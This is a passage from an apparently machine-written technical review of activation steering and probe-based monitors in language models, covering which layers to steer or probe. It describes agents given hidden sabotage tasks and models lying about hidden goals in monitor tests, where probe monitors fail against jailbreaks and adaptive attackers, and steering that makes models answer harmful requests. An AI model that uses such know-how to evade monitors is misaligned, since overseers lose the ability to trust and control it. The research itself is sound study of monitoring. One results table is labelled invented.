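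The simple version of the reconciliation can't explain why some one-word answers are easiest to change at early layers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, computed by subtracting the average activation on plain prompts from the average on prompts containing worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector to the activations on a plain prompt makes the model perform the task. When the task was naming a country's capital, the best layer for steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) averaged 6.5 across prompt formats. Steering at layer 4 produced 88% accuracy, even though the logit lens placed the right capital among its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Billa's measure would therefore have predicted that steering would fail on this task.

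The difference probably lies in what each vector encodes. When Nadaf projected function vectors onto the vocabulary, they mostly gave incoherent tokens instead of answers. He concludes that they encode an operation, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. Billa's vectors were built to encode a particular answer, such as "Paris". The findings are easier to reconcile by whether the direction specifies an output word or an instruction that the model still has to process, regardless of output length.

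Hundia and colleagues' results with one-letter answers fit this version. They balanced the letters across their examples, so the direction had to represent the behaviour rather than favour "A" or "B". In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 21 of 42 raised the share of answers preferring short-term rewards from 24% to 98%, which matched the result at the best layer in their search.

The evidence on where to steer refusal is mixed. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan's harmfulness direction worked far better at layers 5–10 of 19 than at layer 14, as expected for a disposition. But in Billa's small test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing the refusal direction at layer 13 of 16 turned refusals into compliant replies. Refusal may be an unusual disposition because the first few words of a reply largely determine the rest. Late steering could then change the whole reply by changing only how it starts.

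To test the revised account directly, researchers could compute two directions for one concept in one model, one for a particular word and one for the general disposition. They would add each direction at each layer in turn, with the same relative strength, and score both the next word and the full reply. If the account is right, the best layer should depend much more on which direction they add than on which output they score.

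## Why steering tends to work best around the middle

Steering and other edits usually work best between about a third and three-quarters of the way through a model. The table lists cases with different concepts, models and methods. A dash means the study gave no comparable reading depth.

| Concept | Model (layers) | Relative depth where readable | Relative depth where steering or editing worked best | How researchers chose the layer |
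|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of an answer | Qwen3.5-9B (32) | By 0.38 | 0.44 | Steered at ten depths |
| Positive next word | Qwen3.5-9B (32) | By 0.38 | 0.88 | Steered at ten depths |
| Harmfulness | Sarvam-30B (19) | – | 0.26–0.53 | Compared several layers |
| Refusal | 13 instruct models (18–80) | – | 0.26–0.78, median 0.56 | Searched the first 80% of layers |
| Harmful requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat (32) | 0.19–0.44 | 0.19–0.44 (freezing) | Froze three blocks in turn |
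| Character traits | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 0.50 | 0.71 | Steered every fourth layer |
| Impression of the user | Llama 2 13B chat (40) | 0.33 | 0.33 | Steered every other layer |
| Assistant character | Qwen3 32B (64) | 0.50 (layer used) | 0.72–0.83 (capping) | Capped blocks at different depths |
| Harm in images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | 0.71 | 0.36–0.64 | Compared three ranges |
| Emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28), Phi-4-Multimodal (32), MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | 0.96, 0.78, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.47, 0.53 | Steered every layer |
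| A factual answer, such as "Paris" | Gemma-2-2B (26) | From 0.69 (logit lens) | About 0.9 | Steered every layer |
| The task of naming a capital | Llama-3.1-8B, base (32) | Hardly at any depth (logit lens) | 0.20 | Compared layers |

These results fit "the middle" only loosely. Particular output words were easiest to change near the end, and the vector for naming capitals worked best a fifth of the way through the model. Some peaks are also slight, such as the one for images. There are four main explanations for the pattern, and more than one could be right.

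### After the concept forms, before the words appear

One explanation, which follows from the four-stage hypothesis, is that steering fails in early layers because the model hasn't formed the concept yet, and in late layers because its output words are already determined. This predicts that the best steering layer comes after the concept becomes readable and before the matching words rank highest in the logit lens.

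Wang and colleagues checked this order in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using 30 prompts for each of three emotions. In the logit lens, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth through layer 22, then jumped to first or second place at layer 23 of 28. Steering had already peaked at about layer 19, and probe accuracy had levelled off at layer 20.

The jump and the steering peak occur in the expected order, but the result only just passed the researchers' test. They had decided before measuring that the peak should lie within four layers of the jump, and it was exactly four layers away. The peak also moved between layers 18 and 20 depending on the steering strength, and at the weaker strength it would have failed the test.

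Character traits also fit the prediction, since they became readable before the best steering depth in Qwen2.5-7B. Factual answers contradict it, because steering towards them worked only once they were readable with the logit lens, when it should have been too late under this explanation. So the explanation is more convincing for dispositions, such as cheerfulness, than for single words.

### Enough layers remain to act on the change

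A push may also need later layers to turn it into behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows a push through the network layer by layer. Subtracting the unsteered run from the steered one in its derivation gives the total change in the final activation:

αv + Σₖ [F(h′ₖ) − F(hₖ)]

Here αv is the push, hₖ and h′ₖ are the activations entering layer k without and with steering, and F is everything that layer adds. The residual stream carries the first term straight to the output. The sum is the total change in what all the layers after the push add. If the push comes after the last layer, the sum is empty, so the push can only favour words it already points towards.

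In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined which later components a refusal vector acts through. They steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 15 of 26 (relative depth 0.58), Llama 3.2 3B at layer 12 of 28 (0.43) and Qwen 3 8B at layer 20 of 36 (0.56). They estimated how much each connection between two components helped change the next token from the unsteered one to the steered one. They then steered the models again, but held all except the most important connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

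They also blocked individual routes through the model while it wrote whole replies. Attention computes scores, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and values, which are the information itself. The table shows how much of the steering effect was lost when each route was blocked, across three models and two tests. One test steered the model to refuse harmless requests, and the other steered it to answer harmful ones.

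| Blocked route | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 9% | 3–15% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% | 47–96% |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47% | 17–86% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45% | 23–76% |

So the vector mostly changes what attention copies and what the MLPs compute, and hardly affects which tokens attention heads attend to. The copying step also makes the vector easier to interpret. One Gemma vector gave meaningless tokens in the logit lens, but after it passed through the value step of an attention head in layer 16, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". Vectors built by three methods relied on largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10–0.42.

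This is strong evidence that refusal steering depends on later layers. It doesn't show how many later layers steering needs, because Cheng and colleagues tested only the best layer in each model. Wang and colleagues' formula, which multiplies readability by the number of remaining layers, doesn't give a consistent number either. The best-fitting minimum number of remaining layers was 0 in Qwen and MiniCPM but 14 in Phi-4.

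The number of remaining layers can't fully explain where steering works best, because the first layer would then be the best place to steer, and it usually isn't. The previous explanation helps here because an early layer, despite having many layers above it, may not yet contain the concept.

### Training a separate vector for each layer

Steering may work poorly at a layer because the layer is unsuitable or because the researchers used the wrong vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) reduced the second problem by training a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). They froze the model and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to find the vector that most improved the answers when added at that layer.

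The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model picked each token at random according to its probabilities, as in training, and "greedy" means it always picked the most likely token. Layers are numbered from 0, with Qwen's listed first.

| Layer steered | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
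| First | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| One quarter (7, 8) | 37.3 | 41.3 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Halfway (14, 16) | 40.0 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| Three quarters (21, 24) | 37.5 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Second-to-last (26, 30) | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last (27, 31) | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, no vector | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, steering recovers most of the gain from full fine-tuning at many layers. Even at the first layer, it recovers 71% of the gain in Qwen and 63% in Llama. But some of that gain comes from making the output less random, which greedy decoding does without a vector. With greedy decoding, Qwen still scores similarly across a broad range of layers, with its highest score near the middle. Llama scores highest earlier, with 26.6 at layer 10, and gains almost nothing from steering at three-quarters depth or at the last layer.

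These results weaken the claim that a concept must already have formed before steering can work. A difference of means can only capture a distinction that the layer already represents, whereas training can find any change to the activations that later layers turn into better answers. Early layers may therefore be better for steering than other experiments suggest. However, mathematical skill is a different target from truth or refusal, and nobody has run the same comparison on those.

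The last layer also worked differently from the rest, as the formula for the two routes would suggest. In Qwen, its vector mainly raised the probability of opening the reply with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt recovered about three-quarters of the vector's benefit. The average changes that vectors from all other layers produced in the final activation were similar to each other, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the change from the last-layer vector.

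Layers can also differ for reasons other than depth. Qwen's sampled score fell to about 21 at layers 23 and 24, then recovered to 38.2 at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the step that rescales the input to layer 25, because a vector trained just after that step worked normally. Someone searching for the best layer could mistake a dip like this for the end of the useful range.

### Later layers can undo a push

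The layers after a steering push don't always help it take effect. *Stories in Space* attributes the rapid fading of its single-layer push to self-repair. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions of activation space, called basins, that later layers tend to preserve against small disturbances, which might explain the fading. The paper switched a Llama model between languages at layer 16 by choosing a steering strength for each input that moved the activation into another basin. On this account, a push that is slightly too weak could lose most of its effect, however many layers remain.

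Steered models sometimes also correct themselves in words. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering every generated token towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered at layer 33 of 80 (relative depth 0.41), was explaining how to calculate a probability when it began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while still being steered.

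Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models, and no model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. The researchers steered at layer 33 instead of layer 50 because the self-corrections were clearer there. They suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to correct its effect, but they picked the layer for its results and didn't test this explanation separately.

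A control experiment points to a simpler cause for the restart itself, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger one without any layer detecting the steering. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginning of a reply, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same prompts.

The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after relevant text written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own self-correction. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from processing inside the model that counteracts the steering. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts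 from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features didn't lower it.

A steering effect that fades within a few layers is better evidence about depth than these corrections in the model's output, which depend heavily on text the model has already written. Both show why steering at an early layer can fail even when many layers remain.

### Activations grow with depth

Every layer adds to the residual stream, which usually gets longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) identifies this growth as a cause of uneven influence between layers. It matters for steering because each layer rescales its input before using it, so a push has its effect mainly by turning the activation. If the push is at right angles to the activation, the angle θ is given by

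tan θ = length of push / length of activation

A push of length 8 turns an activation of length 10 by about 39 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only about 5 degrees. A push of fixed length should therefore have less effect in later layers, where activations are longer, and this decline should disappear when the push is scaled to the activation's length.

The growth of activations in later layers can't be the whole reason steering weakens there. Wang and colleagues always made their push 12% as long as the activation, which turns the activation by about 7 degrees if the push is at right angles to it. Steering towards emotions still had almost no effect in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Truth steering also faded after mid-depth in Llama-3.1-8B, even when researchers allowed larger side effects in later layers. Sinii and colleagues' training could adjust the length of each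 vector, but steering at Llama's last layer still worked poorly.

It may still contribute where researchers use the same strengths at every layer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest strength at which individual sparse-autoencoder features raised refusal by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of features never reached that increase at layer 20 of 42 (relative depth 0.48), compared with 46% at layer 36 (0.86). In Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 12% at layer 20 of 26 to 27% at layer 22. In Llama-3.1-8B, every feature tested reached that increase at both layer 15 and layer 23 of 32.

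The Gemma results are what we would expect if activations grow with depth, but Khan and colleagues tested different features at each layer, and the later ones may have less to do with refusal. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, strong steering made the text incoherent, which suggests the push was too disruptive rather than too weak. In an earlier study, refusal steering in Gemma-2-9B also needed smaller strengths at deeper layers. These findings may conflict with the growth explanation because "strength" often multiplies a vector taken from the activations themselves. If that vector also gets longer with depth, the same strength gives a larger push.

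If growth were the only factor, steering would work best at the first layers, so growth can help explain only why steering works less well after the middle layers.

### Researchers look in the middle

Part of the pattern may come from where researchers look. The main search for refusal directions excluded the last fifth of layers, so it could not have found a peak there. Other studies use the middle by default. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers models acting as agents, applies its vectors at layers 17–19 in Qwen3-8B, about halfway through the model's 36 layers. Success at a default layer doesn't show that the layer works better than others.

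The available tools also limit which layers researchers can choose. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to steer Gemma-2-27B (46 layers) at about 60% of depth, but published autoencoders existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. They tried layers 22 and 34 and kept 22 because it produced more self-correction. They steered all five models in their comparison at depths between 41% and 62%.

How researchers choose a layer can also bias the results. *TopoSteer* (2026) notes that earlier methods for choosing a layer scored activations but did not test the choice by steering the model, and that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best layers vary from one input to another, although researchers commonly use the same layers for a whole task. If some inputs respond best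 to steering at early layers and others at late layers, a single layer chosen for all of them could fall in the middle without being the best for many of them.

Steering also worked better around the middle in some studies that tested the full depth, so search habits don't fully explain the pattern. Emotion steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was weak at both ends of the network, and trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked best near the middle. For factual answers, however, full-depth tests found peaks in late layers. Searching mostly in the middle therefore probably makes a real tendency look stronger than it is and hides exceptions.

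### Models that respond poorly at most depths

All four explanations depend on a model responding well to steering at some layer, but this wasn't clearly true of every one of the three models in the emotion study. Steering four layers together raised the probability of joy by 0.415 in Phi-4-Multimodal but had no clear effect in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found much wider differences. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, translating words and naming capitals. They built function vectors by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. Their task vectors replace the activation from a plain prompt with the activation from one with examples. For both methods, they tried every layer and kept the best one.

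The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which steering reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieved with five worked examples in its prompt.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, tuned strength and number of heads | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Steering failed at every layer in some models, and where it worked, the best layers varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a fixed choice of depth would have missed much of their effect. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking these differences to the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the activation function or other design choices. The tasks were simple word exercises, so the failure rates may not carry over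 to refusal or persona, but the results are still good evidence against assuming that the middle layers work best in every model.

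## Choosing layers for monitors and for steering

The best layer varies between models, so developers have to choose one for each model and each purpose. The exact layer matters less for monitors than for steering, because probe accuracy often stays nearly flat over much of the network, while steering effects rise and fall with depth. A monitor can also read several layers at once, so developers don't have to pick a single one.

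### Monitors that read one layer, six or all of them

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single layer from the middle of the model. Most of the design work went into combining information across tokens, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. For example, if 20 tokens each score 5 for harm and all others score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.001 in one of 100,000.

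One of the new designs, MultiMax, passes each token's activation through a small network to get a vector yⱼ, then computes

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where each vₕ is a learned direction. For each direction, only the highest-scoring token counts, so harmless text can't dilute the score. A long harmless prompt does give more chances for a stray high score, however. The probe that the team eventually selected takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest window.

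This probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the other requests to Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor Gemini's users. The new designs fixed much of the problem with long prompts, but the probes still had difficulty with jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, and they did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

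*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained to detect when Claude Sonnet 4 is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At each token, the probe reads the activations from all layers, joined into one long vector. It smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so it can stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it. Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

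In the full system, the probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about 40 times less computation than running a language-model classifier on every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, but none found a method that worked on all eight target questions.

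Cunningham and colleagues had plenty of training data, which an all-layer probe needs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared such a probe with one that reads a single layer at the last token, using 20 base models and between 32 and a million labelled examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. For each model, they describe the all-layer probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, by

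E = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, F is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and B is a constant fitted to each task and model family. With no labels, the error is 0.5, or chance. The single-layer probe follows a similar curve but approaches its own lowest error with fewer labels.

For judging facts with Qwen2.5-32B, the all-layer probe overtook the single-layer probe at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 that curves fitted to smaller Qwen models had predicted. The switch point varies across models and tasks. Always switching at 10,000 labels picked the better probe, or one almost as good, in 68% of cases, compared with 82% for the fitted curves. The all-layer probe also scores every token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of extra layers.

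*Telling FIBS* uses an intermediate number of layers, six. Its "axial" probe is a small transformer that repeatedly combines information across tokens within each layer, then across the six layers at each token. This design could suit lie detection, since a model's representation of the truth and its answer may be readable at different depths, but the results don't show that the probe uses this difference.

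The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for false statements, then tested them on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their assigned work. After each action, the monitor added a question about misbehaviour and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, so detecting the secret instruction alone would not have been enough to score this well.

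Probes do only slightly better than text monitors, but they can also catch lies that leave no trace in the text. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. The axial probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. It did worse on long episodes, where general questions about misbehaviour caused false alarms. Asking about "a hidden side task" worked better, but requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

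### What extra layers cost

Probing extra layers adds almost no computation while the model runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The larger burden is storing activations for training. At two bytes per number, 100 million tokens of Qwen2.5-7B take about 0.7 terabytes for one layer and 20 terabytes for all 28.

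Reading several layers protects against choosing the wrong depth. This matters most for monitors that cover several concepts, since the best depth varies with the concept and, as hallucination probes showed, with the model. But extra layers can't make up for reading the wrong token, as the work behind Latent Guard showed when it contrasted harmfulness and refusal readings.

A monitor that reads a single early layer can also act before the rest of the network runs. In a 32-layer model, stopping at layer 12 saves up to five-eighths of the computation for that pass. For a short prompt this saves little, because blocking the request after the full pass already avoids generating the reply. Reading early matters more when the monitor is used to trigger steering. To trigger an edit at layer 16 in the same pass, the probe has to read layer 16 or earlier. A probe at a later layer reads activations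 that the edit has already changed, so its threshold may no longer be right.

### Ranking layers before steering

Logit-lens accuracy can shorten the search for a steering layer when the target is a factual answer, but it does not detect directions that encode an instruction rather than a word. Three methods from 2026 instead choose a layer by examining the examples used to build the steering vector or the model's response to small changes in it.

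Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, look for layers where the examples agree. Each example gives a contrast vector dᵢ, the activation under a prompt that asks for a trait minus the activation under one that asks for its opposite, both at the last prompt token. The score for a layer is the average similarity over all pairs of examples:

A = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

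They tested 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, with 500 contrast vectors per concept. An automatic search tried combinations of layer and strength, either across all layers or only among the 15 with the highest scores. The restricted search needed 8.2 trials on average to get within 5% of its best result, compared with 13.7 for the full search, and its best result was about as good. The restriction clearly hurt results in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. In most of these 8 cases, agreement at the prompt and agreement during the reply followed different patterns across layers. Developers can check for this difference beforehand.

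This is good evidence that agreement helps narrow the search, but the method doesn't pick a single layer. Fifteen layers are more than half of Gemma-2-2B's 26. The main comparison was with searching every layer, so it doesn't show whether the rule beats searching 15 layers around the middle.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the steering vector v. They define a loss from the probability of a word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as the "I" that opens a refusal, and compute its curvature:

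L(v) = −log P(target word), H = ∂²L / ∂v²

Directions with high curvature are "sharp". A small push along them changes the output a lot, and in different ways for different inputs. Directions with low curvature are "flat". To choose a layer, the researchers keep only the flat part of the difference-of-means vector and measure how often it pushes the model the wrong way. The table shows the best layer for each model and behaviour, with the layers they tried in brackets.

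| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
| Refusal | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |

The table is a weak guide to where to steer. In eight of the twelve cases, the best layer was the shallowest or deepest of the three tried, so a better one may lie outside that range. The paper also lists a wrong-direction rate for each best layer, from 0% to 71%, but ten of the twelve rates equal the layer's relative depth. Layer 10 of 28, for example, is listed at 36%. These rates may be depths entered by mistake, so they can't be used to judge how often the method finds a good layer. The method also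 still requires testing on a small validation set, after about 40 seconds of computation per layer.

The curvature analysis is more useful for repairing a vector. Removing the sharp part, which is 1–5% of the vector's squared length, improved replies in all 25 conditions tested. In Qwen, the original vector was meant to strengthen refusal but lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. The repaired vector raised it to 88–98%. Poor results at a layer in a sweep may therefore be due to the vector rather than the layer.

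*TopoSteer* looks for layers where the examples differ from one another. It puts all the dimensions on a common scale, treats each example's contrast vector as a point, and finds the shortest network of lines that connects the points. The layer's score is the total length of those lines. A variant first scales every contrast vector to length 1, so that only direction counts.

The experiments covered six persona traits in five models. The score is the probability of the answer that fits the trait, and the table shows the average score when one layer is steered. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that favours layers where the two groups of activations separate clearly and the contrast vectors point in similar directions.

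| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

TopoSteer is reported to beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons across budgets of one, two and three layers, but this count uses the better of TopoSteer's two variants each time. With the standard score alone, it wins seven, ties one and loses seven. A developer who doesn't know in advance which variant will do better should expect results closer to the second count.

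TopoSteer also conflicts with Robertson and colleagues' rule, since it favours disagreement between contrast vectors and theirs favours agreement. The conflict is sharpest for the TopoSteer variant that considers only the vectors' directions, which did best on Qwen2.5-3B. Different tests may explain part of the conflict, because Robertson and colleagues scored free-form replies and the TopoSteer experiments scored yes-or-no answers. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, the directions-only variant chose layers 33–35, almost at the end of the network, and these may not suit longer replies. Until someone runs both rules on the same models and tasks, neither is safe to use without testing the layers it recommends.

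Testing layers takes little time. The TopoSteer paper also evaluates W2S-Multi, which uses trials on labelled prompts to learn which layers to choose for each input. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, and the whole evaluation took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4.

### Steering one layer or many

Because prompts can steer a model well, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how prompts change the model's activations. The changes were strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. They then trained vectors to imitate the effect of prompting, at one layer or at all layers. The vectors' strength was either constant or dependent on the token's activation.

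The table shows how strongly replies expressed three traits (malice, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale of 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength so that the text was as coherent as with prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
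| One layer, trained, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, trained, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, trained, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering all layers was much better than steering a single layer in every model, but the advantage depends on how coherent the text has to be. At a lower standard of coherence, the best single-layer method in Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.8 and the best all-layer method scored 99.2. Constant steering at all layers also becomes excessive more easily, so its strength needs more careful tuning.

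These results don't justify adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all layers together, so training could adjust each one for the effects of the others. A difference of means at layer 20 already includes whatever earlier layers contributed to the trait, so adding it after steering those layers partly repeats the same change.

The TopoSteer experiments used untrained vectors, and more layers didn't always help. In Llama-3B, steering at the layers LayerNavigator chose scored 81.4% with two layers but 75.1% with three. The experiments also tested adding layers one at a time and recomputing the vectors after each addition, which should reduce double counting. For the standard TopoSteer score, this lowered the result in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point. A second or third layer is therefore worth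 testing with untrained vectors, but it may not help.

### A worked procedure for a 32-layer model

Suppose a developer wants to make a 32-layer model less sycophantic. The procedure below uses about 4,200 test replies to choose the layer and steering strength, while a full search over the same strengths would use 9,600.

1. **Divide the data.** Use one set of examples to build the vectors, a second to choose the layer, and a third for the final test. Choosing the best of many settings makes its score look too good, and only unused examples can correct this.

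2. **Compute a vector at every layer.** One pass over the first set gives the difference of means v and the activations' typical length at all 32 layers. Agreement between contrast vectors can suggest which layers to try first, but shouldn't rule any out.

3. **Match the push to the activation.** As in the emotion experiments, make each push a fixed share r of the activation's length. Try r = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and subtract the direction if v points towards sycophancy.

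4. **Search coarsely, then finely.** Test every fourth layer from 4 to 32 at all three strengths, with 100 prompts each. Then test the three layers on either side of the best one. Keep the late layers in the coarse search, because some behaviours are easiest to change there.

5. **Compare with other directions.** At the chosen layer, add several random directions of the same length. In Llama-3.3-70B, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, raised one kind of response from 0% to 86% by adding a direction, while a random direction of equal length changed nothing. Random directions are an easy control to beat, since they rarely align with anything the model uses. A stricter one swaps the labels on half the example pairs and computes the vector again.

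6. **Measure the damage.** Run the steered model on ordinary questions, read some of its longer replies, and check whether it refuses harmless requests. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, a refusal vector raised wrongful refusals in Qwen from 4% to 16%, or to 11% after they removed the sharp part. Decide how much damage is acceptable before looking at the results.

The following invented results for r = 0.1 show how steps 4 to 6 work together.

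| Layer | Sycophantic answers | With a random direction | Correct on 1,000 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | – | 70% |
| 8 | 36% | 39% | 69% |
| 12 | 24% | 40% | 69% |
| 16 | 18% | 39% | 68% |
| 20 | 17% | 41% | 63% |
| 24 | 30% | 39% | 68% |

Layer 20 has the lowest rate of sycophancy, but a rate near 20% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, so layers 16 and 20 are effectively tied. If the developer had set a limit of 2 points on damage, layer 16 would pass and layer 20 would not. The fine search would then cover layers 13–15 and 17–19, and the final test would use the third set of examples.

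A developer can choose a layer for a monitor in much the same way, testing a probe at each layer instead of an edit. The selection data should include long prompts, conversations with several turns, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the Gemini and Claude probes had trouble with these. If several layers score about equally well, the developer can use the earliest, or combine a few if there are enough labels.

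After any retraining, the developer should recompute the vectors, refit the probes and reset their thresholds, because training can change the relevant directions, as it did in OLMo-3-7B. After a small update, it makes sense to test the old layer and its neighbours first. If the new vector differs greatly from the old one, or the steering effect has dropped, the developer should repeat the coarse search from layer 4.
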